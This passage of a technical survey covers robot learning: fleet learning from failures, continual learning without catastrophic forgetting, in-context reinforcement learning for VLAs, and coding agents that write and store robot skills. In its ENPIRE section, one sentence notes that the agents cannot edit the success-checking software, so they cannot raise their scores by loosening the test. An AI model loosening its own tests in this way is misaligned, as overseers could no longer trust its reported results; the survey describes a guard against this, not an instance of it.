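| Learning While Deploying, before fleet practice | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after fleet practice | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The overall score of 0.95 averages two measures. Each grocery attempt counted as either a success or a failure. On the long tasks, evaluators scored each step separately, with 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a minor flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure. A run that failed one step in eight would still score 0.875, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean 91% of the long attempts succeeded from start to finish.

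Fleet practice itself raised the overall score by 0.07 and the long-task score by 0.12. The comparison with Recap is less direct because the methods used different data. Recap had twice as much new experience, from two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each, but lacked the play recordings that Learning While Deploying used from the start.

In a more controlled test, replacing only the value distribution with a single number lowered the long-task score after fleet practice from 0.91 to 0.78. Adjusting τ to the model's uncertainty helped less, raising the overall score before fleet practice from 0.84 to 0.88. The final policy was about 24 seconds faster on the long tasks than the one trained only on demonstrations.

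### Collective Experience Learning: using failures as search queries

Learning While Deploying still relies on operators to step in and correct robots. Collective Experience Learning, which appeared in October 2026, removes that requirement after an initial training stage. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it with up to 96 AgiBot G2 robots, training a separate policy for each of five tasks.

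Each policy first learns from demonstrations and human corrections. The robots then work without corrections while operators label every attempt as a success or a failure. Successful attempts go into a shared buffer, and the policy learns to imitate them. The system never imitates failed attempts, but it uses them to choose which parts of the successful ones to train on more.

One task is packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Suppose a robot knocks the lid over while closing the box, and the recording ends at frame 3,500. The software drops the last 10 frames, since the robot may already have failed by then, and takes the 90 frames before them. At 30 frames per second, this *query* covers the three seconds from frame 3,400 to frame 3,489.

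A frozen image encoder converts the camera views in each frame into a compact set of features. The software combines these with the robot's joint positions, scaling the two parts to the same length so that neither dominates. It keeps only every third frame, which makes the search about six times faster.

The software then looks for a similar stretch in every successful rollout in the buffer. Let d(i, j) be the difference between query frame i and frame j of a successful rollout. The best match has the lowest total difference, calculated as

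D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i − 1, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 2)].

The match can start anywhere in the successful rollout and moves forward one or two frames for each frame of the query. It can last up to about twice as long as the query, so a robot that placed the lid more slowly can still match.

The software keeps the best-matching stretch from each successful rollout, then selects the ten rollouts with the lowest average difference. Suppose one of them matches at frames 3,100 to 3,219, where another robot places the lid correctly. Adding 30 frames on each side gives a six-second segment, from frame 3,070 to frame 3,249, that also shows how the robot approached the lid and what it did next.

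The final step makes the policy practise these segments more often. Every 30-frame action chunk in the buffer has a priority w, which starts at 0.5. After each successful search, the new priority is

w_new = 0.88 × w_old + overlap,

where the overlap is the fraction of the chunk inside a retrieved segment. A new chunk entirely inside the lid segment rises to 1.44, one half inside rises to 0.94, and one outside falls to 0.44. The policy therefore trains on the first about 3.3 times as often as on the last. A chunk that every search retrieved would approach a priority of about 8.3, while one that ten searches in a row missed would fall to about 0.14.

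Yu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this weighting in a simplified task with independent stages. If φ is the chance of failing a stage after reaching it, the immediate benefit of a small amount of extra practice there is proportional to φ². A stage that fails 20% of the time therefore offers four times the benefit of one that fails 10% of the time. They assume that the search favours the stages that fail more often, so the argument needs support from experiments.

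### Results on robots that took no part in training

Yu and colleagues tested every policy on two G2 robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 attempts on each. They also trained versions of RL Token and Recap from the same starting policies, and had six people do the tasks by remote control. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Robots used | Starting policy | RL Token | Recap | Collective Experience Learning | Remote control |
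|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 98.3 | 82.5 |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0 | 75.8 | 82.5 | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 98.3 | 75.0 |

The methods had different amounts of experience, so these comparisons don't show which one learns most from the same amount. RL Token practised on one robot and made only about 40 attempts at phone packing. Recap's single round of training added 458 attempts at that task to its earlier data. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day. With 16 robots, Collective Experience Learning reached 86.7% on phone packing, only slightly above RL Token.

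The effect of fleet size was large. Every robot practised for the same time, so bigger fleets also supplied more data.

| Robots practising phone packing | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Fleets of four and eight robots made the policy worse than it was at the start. The smallest fleet also made it worse on the other four tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not produce enough varied successes to cover the policy's failures. Larger fleets also collected more data, so the experiment can't show whether a small fleet would catch up if it practised for longer.

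Human corrections had scaled less reliably during the initial stage. On stool assembly, success was 80.0% with eight robots but 63.3% with sixteen. Yu and colleagues suggest limited human attention as one possible reason. After training on corrections from a single robot, the policy assembled the stool on the test robots in only 1.7% of attempts, down from 63.3% before the corrections. It may have adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

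Further tests on phone packing with 16 robots examined the search. When the policy practised all successful rollouts equally, success was 64.2%, compared with 86.7% for the full method. The 64.2% was below the starting policy's 79.2%, so imitating the fleet's successes indiscriminately made the policy worse. Keeping the search but removing the extra 30 frames on each side of the matched moment gave 57.5%, the lowest result. A matched moment seems to be of little use without the movements that lead into and out of it.

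The results also depended on how fast old priorities faded. Keeping 80% of the previous priority after each search, rather than 88%, lowered success to 70.8%, and keeping 95% gave 82.5%. Sending the robots a new policy every 500 training steps worked better than every 100 or every 1,500. The two earlier systems sent updates every 25 or 50 steps.

### Keeping 96 robots working

In a large fleet, some robot is nearly always broken or waiting. Yu and colleagues recorded 30 faults on 22 robots during the 96-robot run. Some faults affected several robots at once, and counting each of these groups as one event gives 19 events, or one every 22 minutes on average. Most began with a computer or network problem, such as a machine running out of memory, and nine began with a hardware problem.

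The fleet loses only 1.3% of its working time to the faults, because the system restarts the affected robot's software while the others keep working. The system also stops a restarted robot from following outdated commands. The policy runs on cloud servers, so an action calculated from camera images taken before a crash could arrive after the restart, when the arm is somewhere else. Every message therefore includes the ID of the software process that requested it, and the restarted robot discards replies addressed to the old process.

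A simple model shows why restarting everything would not scale. If N robots each cause λ faults per hour and a full restart takes t hours, the fraction of time left for work is

1 / (1 + Nλt).

With the measured fault rate and a five-minute restart, 96 robots would work 81% of the time, but 1,024 robots would work only 29%.

Waiting for slow robots would have reduced the fleet's output even more. When Yu and colleagues replayed the day's timings with every update delayed until each active robot had finished an attempt, the fleet completed only 33% as many attempts. Even when every pause between attempts was set to that robot's typical length, the fleet completed only 78%, because some attempts took longer than others.

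### Learning from failure, and the work left for people

Learning While Deploying and Collective Experience Learning use failed attempts quite differently. In Learning While Deploying, the critic trains on the failed actions and can learn to give them lower scores. Like Recap's value function, it can trace a late failure to a much earlier mistake. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), AGIBOT's own summary of the system, gives the example of a poor grasp in tea making. The critic can also give credit to the useful parts of a failed attempt.

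The search in Collective Experience Learning covers only the last few seconds of a recording. If the robot did something two minutes earlier that led to failure, the query may lead to the wrong part of the task. The search also needs a suitable success to find, so it can't help with a step that no robot has completed. However, the method doesn't need a critic, and the experience with Recap on groceries suggests that a good critic can be hard to train across many objects.

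Both systems still need a lot of human work. Learning While Deploying began with 336.6 hours of demonstrations as well as the play recordings, and operators continued to intervene during practice. In Collective Experience Learning, people controlled the robots mainly at the start. For phone packing, they contributed to 978 successful rollouts and controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded frames. After that they no longer controlled the robots, but they still monitored safety, labelled every attempt and reset every scene. Unlike the expert work of steering, this routine work grew with the fleet, and with 96 robots it meant labelling and resetting about 24 attempts each minute.

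All three fleets used robots of a single model. Collective Experience Learning also trained a separate policy for each task, so learning to pack phones could not damage a policy that folded clothes. A single policy for many tasks lacks this protection, and Pan and colleagues leave open how a fleet could keep adding skills to such a policy without losing those it already has.

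## Learning new tasks without losing old ones

A policy stores all its skills in the same weights. If the packing firm fine-tunes its mug policy on plates, training makes the demonstrated plate movements more probable, but the objective doesn't penalize losing the mug movements. The robot may then reach for a mug as if it were a plate. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills *catastrophic forgetting*.

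The firm could retrain on the data for every task whenever it adds a new one, but the cost would keep growing. Continual learning methods train mainly on the new data. To keep the policy from losing old skills, they have to limit how much it changes, which also limits how much it can learn.

### Measuring what a policy loses

*Experience replay*, the most common remedy, mixes some old examples into the training for each new task. A study from May 2026, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), tested it on real robots. Let c(i, j) be the policy's score on task i after it has trained on tasks 1 to j, and let K be the number of tasks. The study uses three measures:

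average score = 1/K × Σ c(i, K), adding over all K tasks;

backward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [c(i, K) − c(i, i)], adding over every task except the last;

forward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [c(i, i) − b(i)], adding over every task except the first.

Here b(i) is the score of a model trained on task i alone. Negative backward transfer means forgetting, and positive forward transfer means earlier tasks helped the policy learn later ones. Many studies report forgetting with the sign reversed, so a higher number is worse. Definitions of forward transfer differ so much that its values are comparable only within one study.

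### Ten tasks on real arms

Zhu and colleagues used two robot arms and π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They recorded 4,000 demonstrations: 500 for each of five single-arm tasks and 300 for each of five two-arm tasks. Evaluators scored attempts from 0 to 100 by how many steps the robot completed. The table gives the final scores for the single-arm tasks, in the order the policy learned them.

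| Training | Stack bowls | Hang cup | Press button | Fold towel | Push box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| All tasks together | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |
| One after another | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| One after another, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |

Without replay, the policy learned each task well and then forgot it. The first four tasks averaged 99 right after the policy learned them but ended at (20 + 0 + 20 + 32)/4 = 18, so backward transfer was 18 − 99 = −81. With replay, backward transfer was +1.5. The two-arm tasks gave a similar result, with a final average of 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

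Forward transfer was about +11 on the single-arm tasks with or without replay. Without replay, nearly all of that gain came from folding the towel, on which a separately trained model scored only 52.

Replay also beat training on all the tasks together for the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because learning everything at once creates conflicts between tasks. Most of the difference on the single-arm tasks came from the button task, but replay did better on all five two-arm tasks. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

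### How much to replay, and how often

The *replay ratio* determines how much old data the robot keeps. In the main single-arm experiment, the buffer held 100 demonstrations, 20% of the number recorded for one task, split equally among the earlier tasks. While learning the fifth task, the policy could train on 25 demonstrations of each of the other four. Much smaller buffers also worked. Backward transfer was about −9 with one demonstration of each earlier task and about zero with ten demonstrations in total.

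The *replay frequency* is the probability that a training step uses old data instead of new. Backward transfer was −21.1 at a replay frequency of 5%, +1.5 at 20% and +8.7 at 50%, but at 50% the policy learned new tasks less well. That weaker learning may partly explain the +8.7, because a half-learned task has more room to improve later.

These settings needed adjusting when all ten tasks came in one sequence that alternated between single-arm and two-arm tasks. Training on single-arm tasks damaged the two-arm skills, apparently because it taught the policy to keep the second arm still. Zhu and colleagues raised the replay frequency to 30% and drew two-arm examples twice as often as single-arm ones. With these changes, backward transfer over the full sequence was −2.7.

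### Keeping the meaning of an action fixed

Replay can fail if the scale of the policy's outputs changes between tasks. VLAs usually predict *normalised* actions, which rescale each movement to a range of about −1 to 1. For a movement a, the normalised value is

ã = 2(a − q₁)/(q₉₉ − q₁) − 1,

where q₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in some reference data. The robot reverses the formula to turn the policy's output into a command.

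Suppose a wrist joint usually turns between −10° and 10° in the mug data. An output of 0.5 then means 5°. If the engineers recalculate the range from plate data and get −20° to 20°, the same output means 10°, and the robot overshoots the mug even if none of the model's weights have changed.

In *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of choosing the range, all with the same replay settings. They used the earlier single-arm and two-arm sequences and a reordered version of each. The table gives average final scores.

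| Source of the range | Single-arm | Single-arm, reordered | Two-arm | Two-arm, reordered | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own data | 74.2 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 42.3 | 62.0 |
| First task, then fixed | 97.2 | 45.7 | 97.2 | 68.0 | 77.0 |
| Own data in training, first task's range in use | 51.3 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 13.0 | 25.9 |
| Recalculated at every stage | 73.7 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 32.5 | 59.0 |
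| Separate calibration movements, then fixed (FAN) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 95.3 |

Zhu and colleagues had fixed the expected range of movement from the first task, so their score of 97.2 depended partly on which task came first. The reordered single-arm sequence began with pressing the button, which needs little movement. Larger movements in later tasks fell far outside that range, and the average dropped to 45.7.

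FAN, short for Foresight Action Normalization, sets the range before the first task from eight recordings in which an operator steers the robot through general movements such as reaching, grasping and rotating, without objects from the later tasks. The range must not be too wide either, because a small error in the network's output then becomes a large error in the arm's movement. Making FAN's range 2.5 times wider lowered the score by about 24 points on each reordered sequence.

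### Do pretrained models resist forgetting?

Two simulation studies from March 2026 had more encouraging results. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two VLAs on ten-task sequences from the LIBERO benchmark. With 1,000 stored time steps per earlier task, about 20% of the data, the VLAs' success rates fell by less than 3 percentage points on average. Those of much smaller policies trained from scratch fell by 13 to 25 points.

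The VLAs resisted forgetting only with replay. Without it, they lost 56 to 76 points, close to the 69 and 81 points lost on the real arms. In both studies, plain sequential imitation failed, and a modest amount of replay largely fixed the problem.

Liu and colleagues also found that much of the lost skill was easy to recover. The VLA π0 returned to its earlier peak in about 6–11% of the original training steps, whereas a small policy usually needed more steps than it had the first time. However, the retraining used each task's full set of demonstrations, so a robot can't be retrained this way if its operator has deleted them.

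Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, avoided forgetting without replay by using reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Their VLAs practised simulated tasks one after another and lost less than 2 points on average. Training used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W₀.

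The reinforcement learning was *on-policy*, meaning that it used only fresh attempts by the current policy. It therefore raised or lowered the probability of actions that the policy already tried. Imitation can train the policy to take demonstrated actions that it would almost never have chosen, which tends to change it more. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, forgetting rose to 78.7 points. When they kept reinforcement learning but removed LoRA, forgetting was 40.9 points.

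Their result covers an easier problem than learning an unfamiliar task, because the researchers had already fine-tuned the models on demonstrations from each benchmark and chose tasks on which the models sometimes succeeded. Average success before practice ranged from 19% to 83%. The models also made 3,840 to 10,240 attempts per task, far more than RL Token needed on real hardware.

Zhu and colleagues offer three reasons why simulation might make forgetting look milder:

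- Simulated tasks can be very similar. In one LIBERO set, all ten tasks involve putting a grocery item in a basket.
- Pretraining data may include the benchmark's tasks, so good retention could partly reflect what the model already knew.
- The simulation studies calculated action ranges over the whole sequence, including future tasks, which isn't possible for a working robot.

Zhu and colleagues did not test these reasons separately. Overlap with robot pretraining data can't explain everything, because Liu and colleagues found that a version of π0 with no robot pretraining also lost less than 2 points with the larger buffer. The action range is a plausible cause, since changing it alone raised the average score in the FAN experiments from 25.9 to 95.3.

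### Separate adapters and merged weights

One way to avoid overwriting a skill is to train a separate LoRA correction, or *adapter*, for each task. Hu and colleagues found that this eliminated forgetting, as expected, and came within 2 points of their main method's final success rate. But storage grows with every task, the robot has to load the right adapter, and new tasks gain nothing from earlier ones. CLARE, another 2026 method, adds adapters as needed and chooses between them automatically. Hong and colleagues classify both CLARE and CRL-VLA as methods that change the model or its training rather than the stored data.

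LifelongVLA, which He, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence*, uses only two adapters. A fast one learns from the current task, while a slow one learns from replay and from the previous model's outputs. A small network looks at the scene and instruction and sets the mix:

ΔW = (1 − α)ΔW_fast + αΔW_slow,

with α between 0 and 1. The replay cache stores compressed image and text features instead of whole recordings, with about 50 samples per task. On ten LIBERO tasks, average success was 83.2%, compared with 70.2% for ordinary replay and 7.8% for plain sequential training.

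*Parameter merging* accepts only part of each update. If θ_old and θ_new are the weights before and after learning a task, the robot keeps

θ = θ_old + λ(θ_new − θ_old).

Hu and colleagues tested a merging method called RETAIN with λ = 0.5, which halves every update, including the changes that teach the new skill. Forgetting was at most 3 points, but final success was 4 to 17 points lower than with full updates.

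### When an old instruction triggers a new task

A policy that forgets a task may still move competently but do the wrong job. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot to put an orange on a cutting board, then to move sliced starfruit to a plate, and then to put an orange in a bowl. The replay buffer held 100 individual frames per task. After the third task, the robot succeeded at the first task in 4 of 20 trials, and in 12 it moved the orange towards the bowl. Chen and colleagues call this *instruction takeover*.

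Replay corrects the policy only on scenes stored in its buffer. In a simulated example, the policy's responses to the old instruction changed 22 to 68 times as much on frames missing from the buffer as on stored ones. Replaying the stored frames more often would not directly teach the policy how to respond to other frames.

Their method, *cross-instruction anchoring*, reduces this gap without storing more demonstrations:

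1. Before a new task, the software saves a frozen copy of the policy as a teacher.
2. It takes up to 1,000 frames from the new task and pairs each with an old instruction, such as "put the orange on the board" with a view of the bowl.
3. During training, the new policy learns to respond to these pairs as the teacher does, while continuing to learn from new demonstrations and replay.

The training loss is

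L = L_replay + α × average difference between the policy's and the teacher's responses,

with α = 1 in the experiments. On the real robot, average success over the three tasks was 91.7%, compared with 60.0% for the same replay buffer alone. Across three VLAs in LIBERO, anchoring raised average success by 6.5 to 20.1 points. It requires extra computation and temporary storage during training, but does not slow the robot afterwards. The teacher can also be wrong, in which case the new policy learns to preserve its mistakes.

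### ACCRUE: carrying practice from one task to the next

Most of these methods aim to keep old skills. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) is also meant to make each new task quicker to learn through practice. It builds on RL Token, which trains a small actor and critic to refine the VLA's proposed movements for a single task. ACCRUE carries these networks over to the next task.

Before each new task, the developers fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations from every task so far, then freeze it during practice. A separate, permanently frozen encoder processes images for the actor and critic, so updating the VLA does not change how scenes are represented to them. The learning is *off-policy*, so it can reuse earlier attempts instead of needing new ones for every update.

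The critic learns only from the current task. The actor minimises

[−Q(s, a, ã) + β‖a − ã‖²] + λ‖a_old task − â‖².

The part in brackets follows RL Token's objective and applies to the current task, and ã is again the VLA's proposal. The last part applies to stored situations from earlier tasks and keeps the actor's output close to â, the output of the actor as it was before the new task. Kim and colleagues don't use the critic on those situations because a few stored episodes may not be enough to keep its scores accurate.

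The experiments compared methods in simulation on two groups of assembly tasks, giving each method the same amount of practice. Forgetting is the drop in performance on a task between when the robot learns it and the end of the task sequence.

| Method | Final success, FORGE (3 tasks) | Forgetting | Final success, AutoMate (5 tasks) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared actor and critic, no protection | 68.5% | 40.9 | 76.5% | 17.5 |
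| Penalty for changing important weights | 60.3% | 22.4 | 69.9% | 6.7 |
| Parameter merging | 64.4% | 47.4 | 75.0% | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on replayed data | 62.6% | 51.6 | 77.9% | 17.6 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 59.4% | 6.1 | 73.0% | 1.9 |
| ACCRUE | 91.7% | 6.8 | 86.3% | 5.4 |
| A separate actor and critic for each task | 91.9% | – | 87.9% | – |

Hu and colleagues' method again forgot little, but it learned much less from this limited practice. ACCRUE performed almost as well as keeping a separate pair of networks for every task. Using the critic on replayed data gave little or no protection against forgetting, which supports restricting the critic to the current task.

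Kim and colleagues tested ACCRUE on a real arm with one sequence of three insertion tasks and another of five assembly tasks, keeping 20 practice episodes from each completed task. ACCRUE needed 31.0% to 68.5% less robot time to reach 19 successes in 20 attempts than starting a new actor and critic for each task. When tested again later, the robot still succeeded in 18 to 20 of 20 trials on every earlier task.

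These savings do not include the time people spent recording demonstrations, and the store of demonstrations grows with every task. In a simulated test, keeping only 5% of the old demonstrations for fine-tuning the VLA lowered ACCRUE's final success rate from 96.1% to 89.4%. The real-robot trials also began with the part already in the gripper, and each sequence had at most five tasks, all related kinds of assembly.

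## Learning through memory, written notes and stored programs

A robot whose weights stay fixed can't lose old skills through retraining, but it has to store new experience somewhere else.

### Past attempts as part of the input

A robot can keep experience in its policy's input. The history h in a policy π(a | h, c) usually covers only the current attempt. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, h covers several attempts and includes the reward from each. Rapid Motor Adaptation, an earlier related method for four-legged robots, uses no rewards. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied in-context reinforcement learning to VLAs.

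A VLA has to be trained to use a record of its failures. Shi and colleagues build training sequences that begin with poor attempts and end with good ones. The policy learns to predict each action from everything that came before, and so learns how behaviour should change with experience. Some sequences come from successive stages of reinforcement learning in simulation. For a fruit-placing task on a real arm, a person at first made no corrections, then corrected the first third of each attempt, then two thirds, and finally controlled almost all of it. The success rate in these recordings rose from 35% to 93%.

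In the version for real robots, most of the VLA stays frozen even during this training. The VLA's encoder turns the images and instruction into internal values z. A small added network reads the history and calculates a correction Δz, and the VLA's frozen action part receives

z′ = z + Δz.

The correction starts at zero, so training begins from the VLA's existing behaviour. Once the robot is working, no weights change at all.

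On twelve simulated tasks, the history raised average success from 50.9% to 63.4%, compared with 60.0% for a reinforcement learning method that does update the weights. The gain was smaller, from 53.3% to 60.6%, on the six tasks that weren't used to produce training histories. On the real arm, the new policy placed fruit correctly in 42% of first attempts, slightly below the original VLA's 47%, but in 62% of fourth attempts. Most of the gain came from apples and starfruit, since the exact grasp point mattered less for grapes, which are small and soft.

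A further experiment tested whether the policy was using the rewards. The researchers put a green plate and a yellow plate on the table and told the robot to put a power adapter "into the plate", without saying which one counted. They made the training data from 185 successful demonstrations by relabelling the rewards. The same first attempt appeared once with a reward of 1, followed by more placements on that plate, and once with a reward of 0, followed by placements on the other, so the policy had to use the reward to determine what to do next. In 44 test runs, success rose after the first reward.

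In two simulated tasks, success stayed near zero when the researchers cleared the memory. When they replayed only the first attempt's history, performance improved once and then levelled off. When they loaded the history from one run into another with the objects in new positions, initial success rose from about 55% to 70% on one task and from 65% to 85% on the other.

The length of the history is the main constraint, so lessons that must last for months need a more durable form of storage. Comparing every moment with every earlier one takes a lot of computation when the history is long, so VLRLA processes a short window at a time and carries forward stored results from earlier windows. Doubling the context length from 4 to 8 made little difference. But the training sequences covered only two to six attempts, and the fruit tests stopped after four, so there is no evidence yet that the policy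 would keep improving over hundreds of attempts.

### Writing, running and repairing programs

A stored program can last as long as someone keeps the file. Code as Policies (2023) had a language model write Python programs that called ready-made functions for finding objects and moving the arm. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that newer systems have built around such programs. A model writes a program, a robot or simulator runs it, and a judge decides whether it worked. The program is then either repaired or added to the skill library. Ordinary software is usually easy to test, but here every test requires an attempt at the task, and someone has to build a judge, which may be wrong.

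ASPIRE follows this loop closely. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, give a separate coding agent each task, while a coordinator manages a skill library that all the agents share. One of the tasks is to drive a simulated household robot to a table and pick up a radio:

1. The agent writes a program and runs it. The harness records every function call, with its inputs, its result and the camera images from just before and after.
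2. The robot fails to reach the radio. The record shows that it located the radio correctly, but the navigation function kept returning a planning error. The chosen stopping point was within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the margin that the planner keeps clear of obstacles.
3. The agent leaves the vision and grasping code alone. It adds a routine that tries stopping points on several sides of the radio, then looks for the radio again from a side the robot can reach.
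4. The new program picks up the radio, and the agent checks it on a set of practice scenes.
5. The agent proposes a skill that describes the failure, when the fix applies and what to do, with a short code sketch if one would help. The skill covers any object near an obstacle, so it can be useful for tasks that have nothing to do with radios.
6. A fresh agent tries the original task with the proposed skill. The coordinator adds the skill to the library only if this agent reproduces the success.

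Later agents read the relevant skills before writing their own programs. If an agent keeps patching the same failing approach, ASPIRE can also run an *evolutionary search*. In each round, the agent writes several different programs based on the three best so far and how they failed, and the harness tests them all.

Lu and colleagues measured what these parts contribute on LIBERO-Pro, a version of the LIBERO benchmark that moves the objects or changes the task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 14% of attempts when it wrote programs without the debugging tools. Adding the execution records, repairs and skill library raised this to 62%, and evolutionary search raised it to 72%. The 62% result comes from adding the debugging tools and the library together, so it doesn't show how much the library alone helped.

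Search matters much less with newer models. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached 96–99% success through debugging alone, and search added at most 2 percentage points to the average for any group of tasks. It still helped with some of the hardest tasks. With search, for example, Opus 5 went from never getting a mug into a microwave to succeeding 42% of the time. The model can matter more than any other part of the system. On one group of ten tasks, with an initially empty library, success ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Opus 5.5.

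ASPIRE scored 72% on the tests where the VLA π0.5 scored 13%, but ASPIRE's score measures performance after practice on each task. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) points out that ASPIRE developed a separate program for each altered task, using up to 75 rollouts before the evaluation, plus any that the search required.

In a stricter test, Opus 4.6 used a skill library to attempt longer, unfamiliar tasks, with no debugging allowed. Its success rate was 4.7% with an empty library, 13.7% with skills from 25 earlier tasks, 21.5% with skills from 50 and 30.5% with skills from 90. This is better evidence that the stored skills themselves help, although most attempts failed even with the largest library.

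ASPIRE has also learned on real hardware. GPT-6 Astra used a two-armed robot to solve Rubik's Cubes, saving notes on how to hold the cube, turn a single layer and recover from slips. The first attempt ended after 51 minutes and three turns, with the cube unsolved. On the third, the robot solved the cube in 25 turns over 77 minutes. The average time per turn fell from about 17 minutes to 3, and the estimated model cost per turn fell from $16.85 to $2.89. People supplied initial guidance and reset the scene between attempts. All three attempts took place in one continuous session, so the agent could draw on its conversation history as well as its notes.

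### Notes that another model can use

Some failures begin long before the robot gets stuck. Recap deals with this by training a value function. *ReTrace* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model review the attempt and write down what to change. In one example, GPT-6 Astra chose the robot's movements directly while learning to insert a plug. In the first attempt it grasped, lifted and rotated the plug, but the camera on the robot's wrist then hung lower than the prongs and would have hit something during insertion. The review traced the problem to the original grasp and proposed tilting the gripper by 0.5 radians, about 29°. The second attempt was better, but the tilt was still too small. The third attempt succeeded with a tilt of 0.9 radians, about 52°.

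Each correction changes one factor, and the system limits how many corrections it tries at once, so it's easier to tell which one helped when comparing two attempts. The system records useful corrections in a written skill, along with warnings about changes that didn't work.

Astra learned the skills at a high reasoning setting, which lets the model think for longer. The researchers then gave the notes on these skills to Astra at a low setting and to another model, GPT-6 Sol. The table shows success with and without the notes, over ten trials each.

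| Model using the notes | Stacking blocks | Inserting a plug | Pouring a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low setting | 80% → 100% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 30% → 80% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 90% |

Without notes, Astra scored 10% on the plug and 20% on the ball at the high reasoning setting. A short written record of a few attempts therefore helped more than the extra reasoning. But Sol's result on the plug shows that a model can have the right advice and still fail to carry it out.

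Adding code to written notes can help. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboSkill, a system in which each skill is a package of written advice, reusable code and records of earlier attempts. One piece of code measures a table's height by lowering the gripper until it touches the surface. When the researchers removed the code from the packages in simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success rate fell from 67.5% to 15.0%. The success rates of the three stronger models changed by less than 3 percentage points, but all three took longer.

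One model can also use RoboSkill packages made by another. On six easy tasks with a real arm, Sol succeeded in 4 of 30 trials on its own and in 21 of 30 with packages that Astra had made. Across twelve real tasks, Astra's own packages raised its success rate from 86% to 94%. However, success at pulling a string out of a needle fell from 7 in 10 to 5 in 10.

These agents are still slow. Astra averaged 17.7 minutes to press a button without a saved skill and 9.1 minutes with one. Most of the other tasks took longer.

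### Turning repairs into training

A VLA moves much faster than an agent that stops to reason, so a robot may do better to use the agent to solve problems and the VLA for routine work. *RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. The VLA attempts a set of tasks, and a coding agent tries to fix each failure. The agent tries programs alone, programs guided by a demonstration, and programs that call the VLA for part of the task. If several solutions work, the system keeps the one with the smoothest motion. Successful repairs go into the skill library, and recordings of them become training data for the VLA.

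Training also uses pairs of recordings that start from the same situation, one showing the VLA's failure and the other the repair. Let δ⁺ be the change in the policy's error at predicting the repaired actions since the round began, and δ⁻ the same change for the failed actions. Training minimises the average of

(max{δ⁺ − δ⁻, −m} + m)².

This term reaches zero once the policy has shifted towards the repair by a margin m. Other terms penalize the policy for getting worse at the repaired actions or changing weights that matter for earlier tasks.

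Over eight rounds on LIBERO-Pro, the VLA's success rate without the agent rose from 11.0% to 84.1%, and its success rate with the agent and skill library rose from 30.4% to 90.5%. RoboEvo² therefore loses the protection of fixed weights, but its robot becomes faster and needs the agent less often. On a real Unitree G1-D robot, programs developed in simulation collected 120 demonstrations. A policy trained on them succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 80% for a policy trained on 200 human demonstrations.

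In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents work on the training procedure itself. They first write software that resets the scene and judges success, using a few minutes of example recordings and feedback from people. With a zip tie, for instance, the software checks from two camera views whether the strap has passed through the head. The agents can't change this software afterwards, so they can't raise their scores by loosening the test. They then read research papers, edit the training code, run the resulting policies on real robots and study the logs, without human help.

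The agents produced policies with a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. An attempt counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight retries. A policy that succeeded on 44% of independent tries would reach the same rate over eight tries, although the policy here could also learn from seeing its previous miss. Using eight robots and agents instead of one cut the time for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, but language-model use grew faster than the number of robots.

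All three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of them failed with a real robot. The agents that solved pin insertion wrote notes on what they had learned about training. Xiao and colleagues gave these notes to agents starting on a different task, fitting a graphics card into its socket, and those agents also reached a high success rate.

### What happens to a stored skill on another robot

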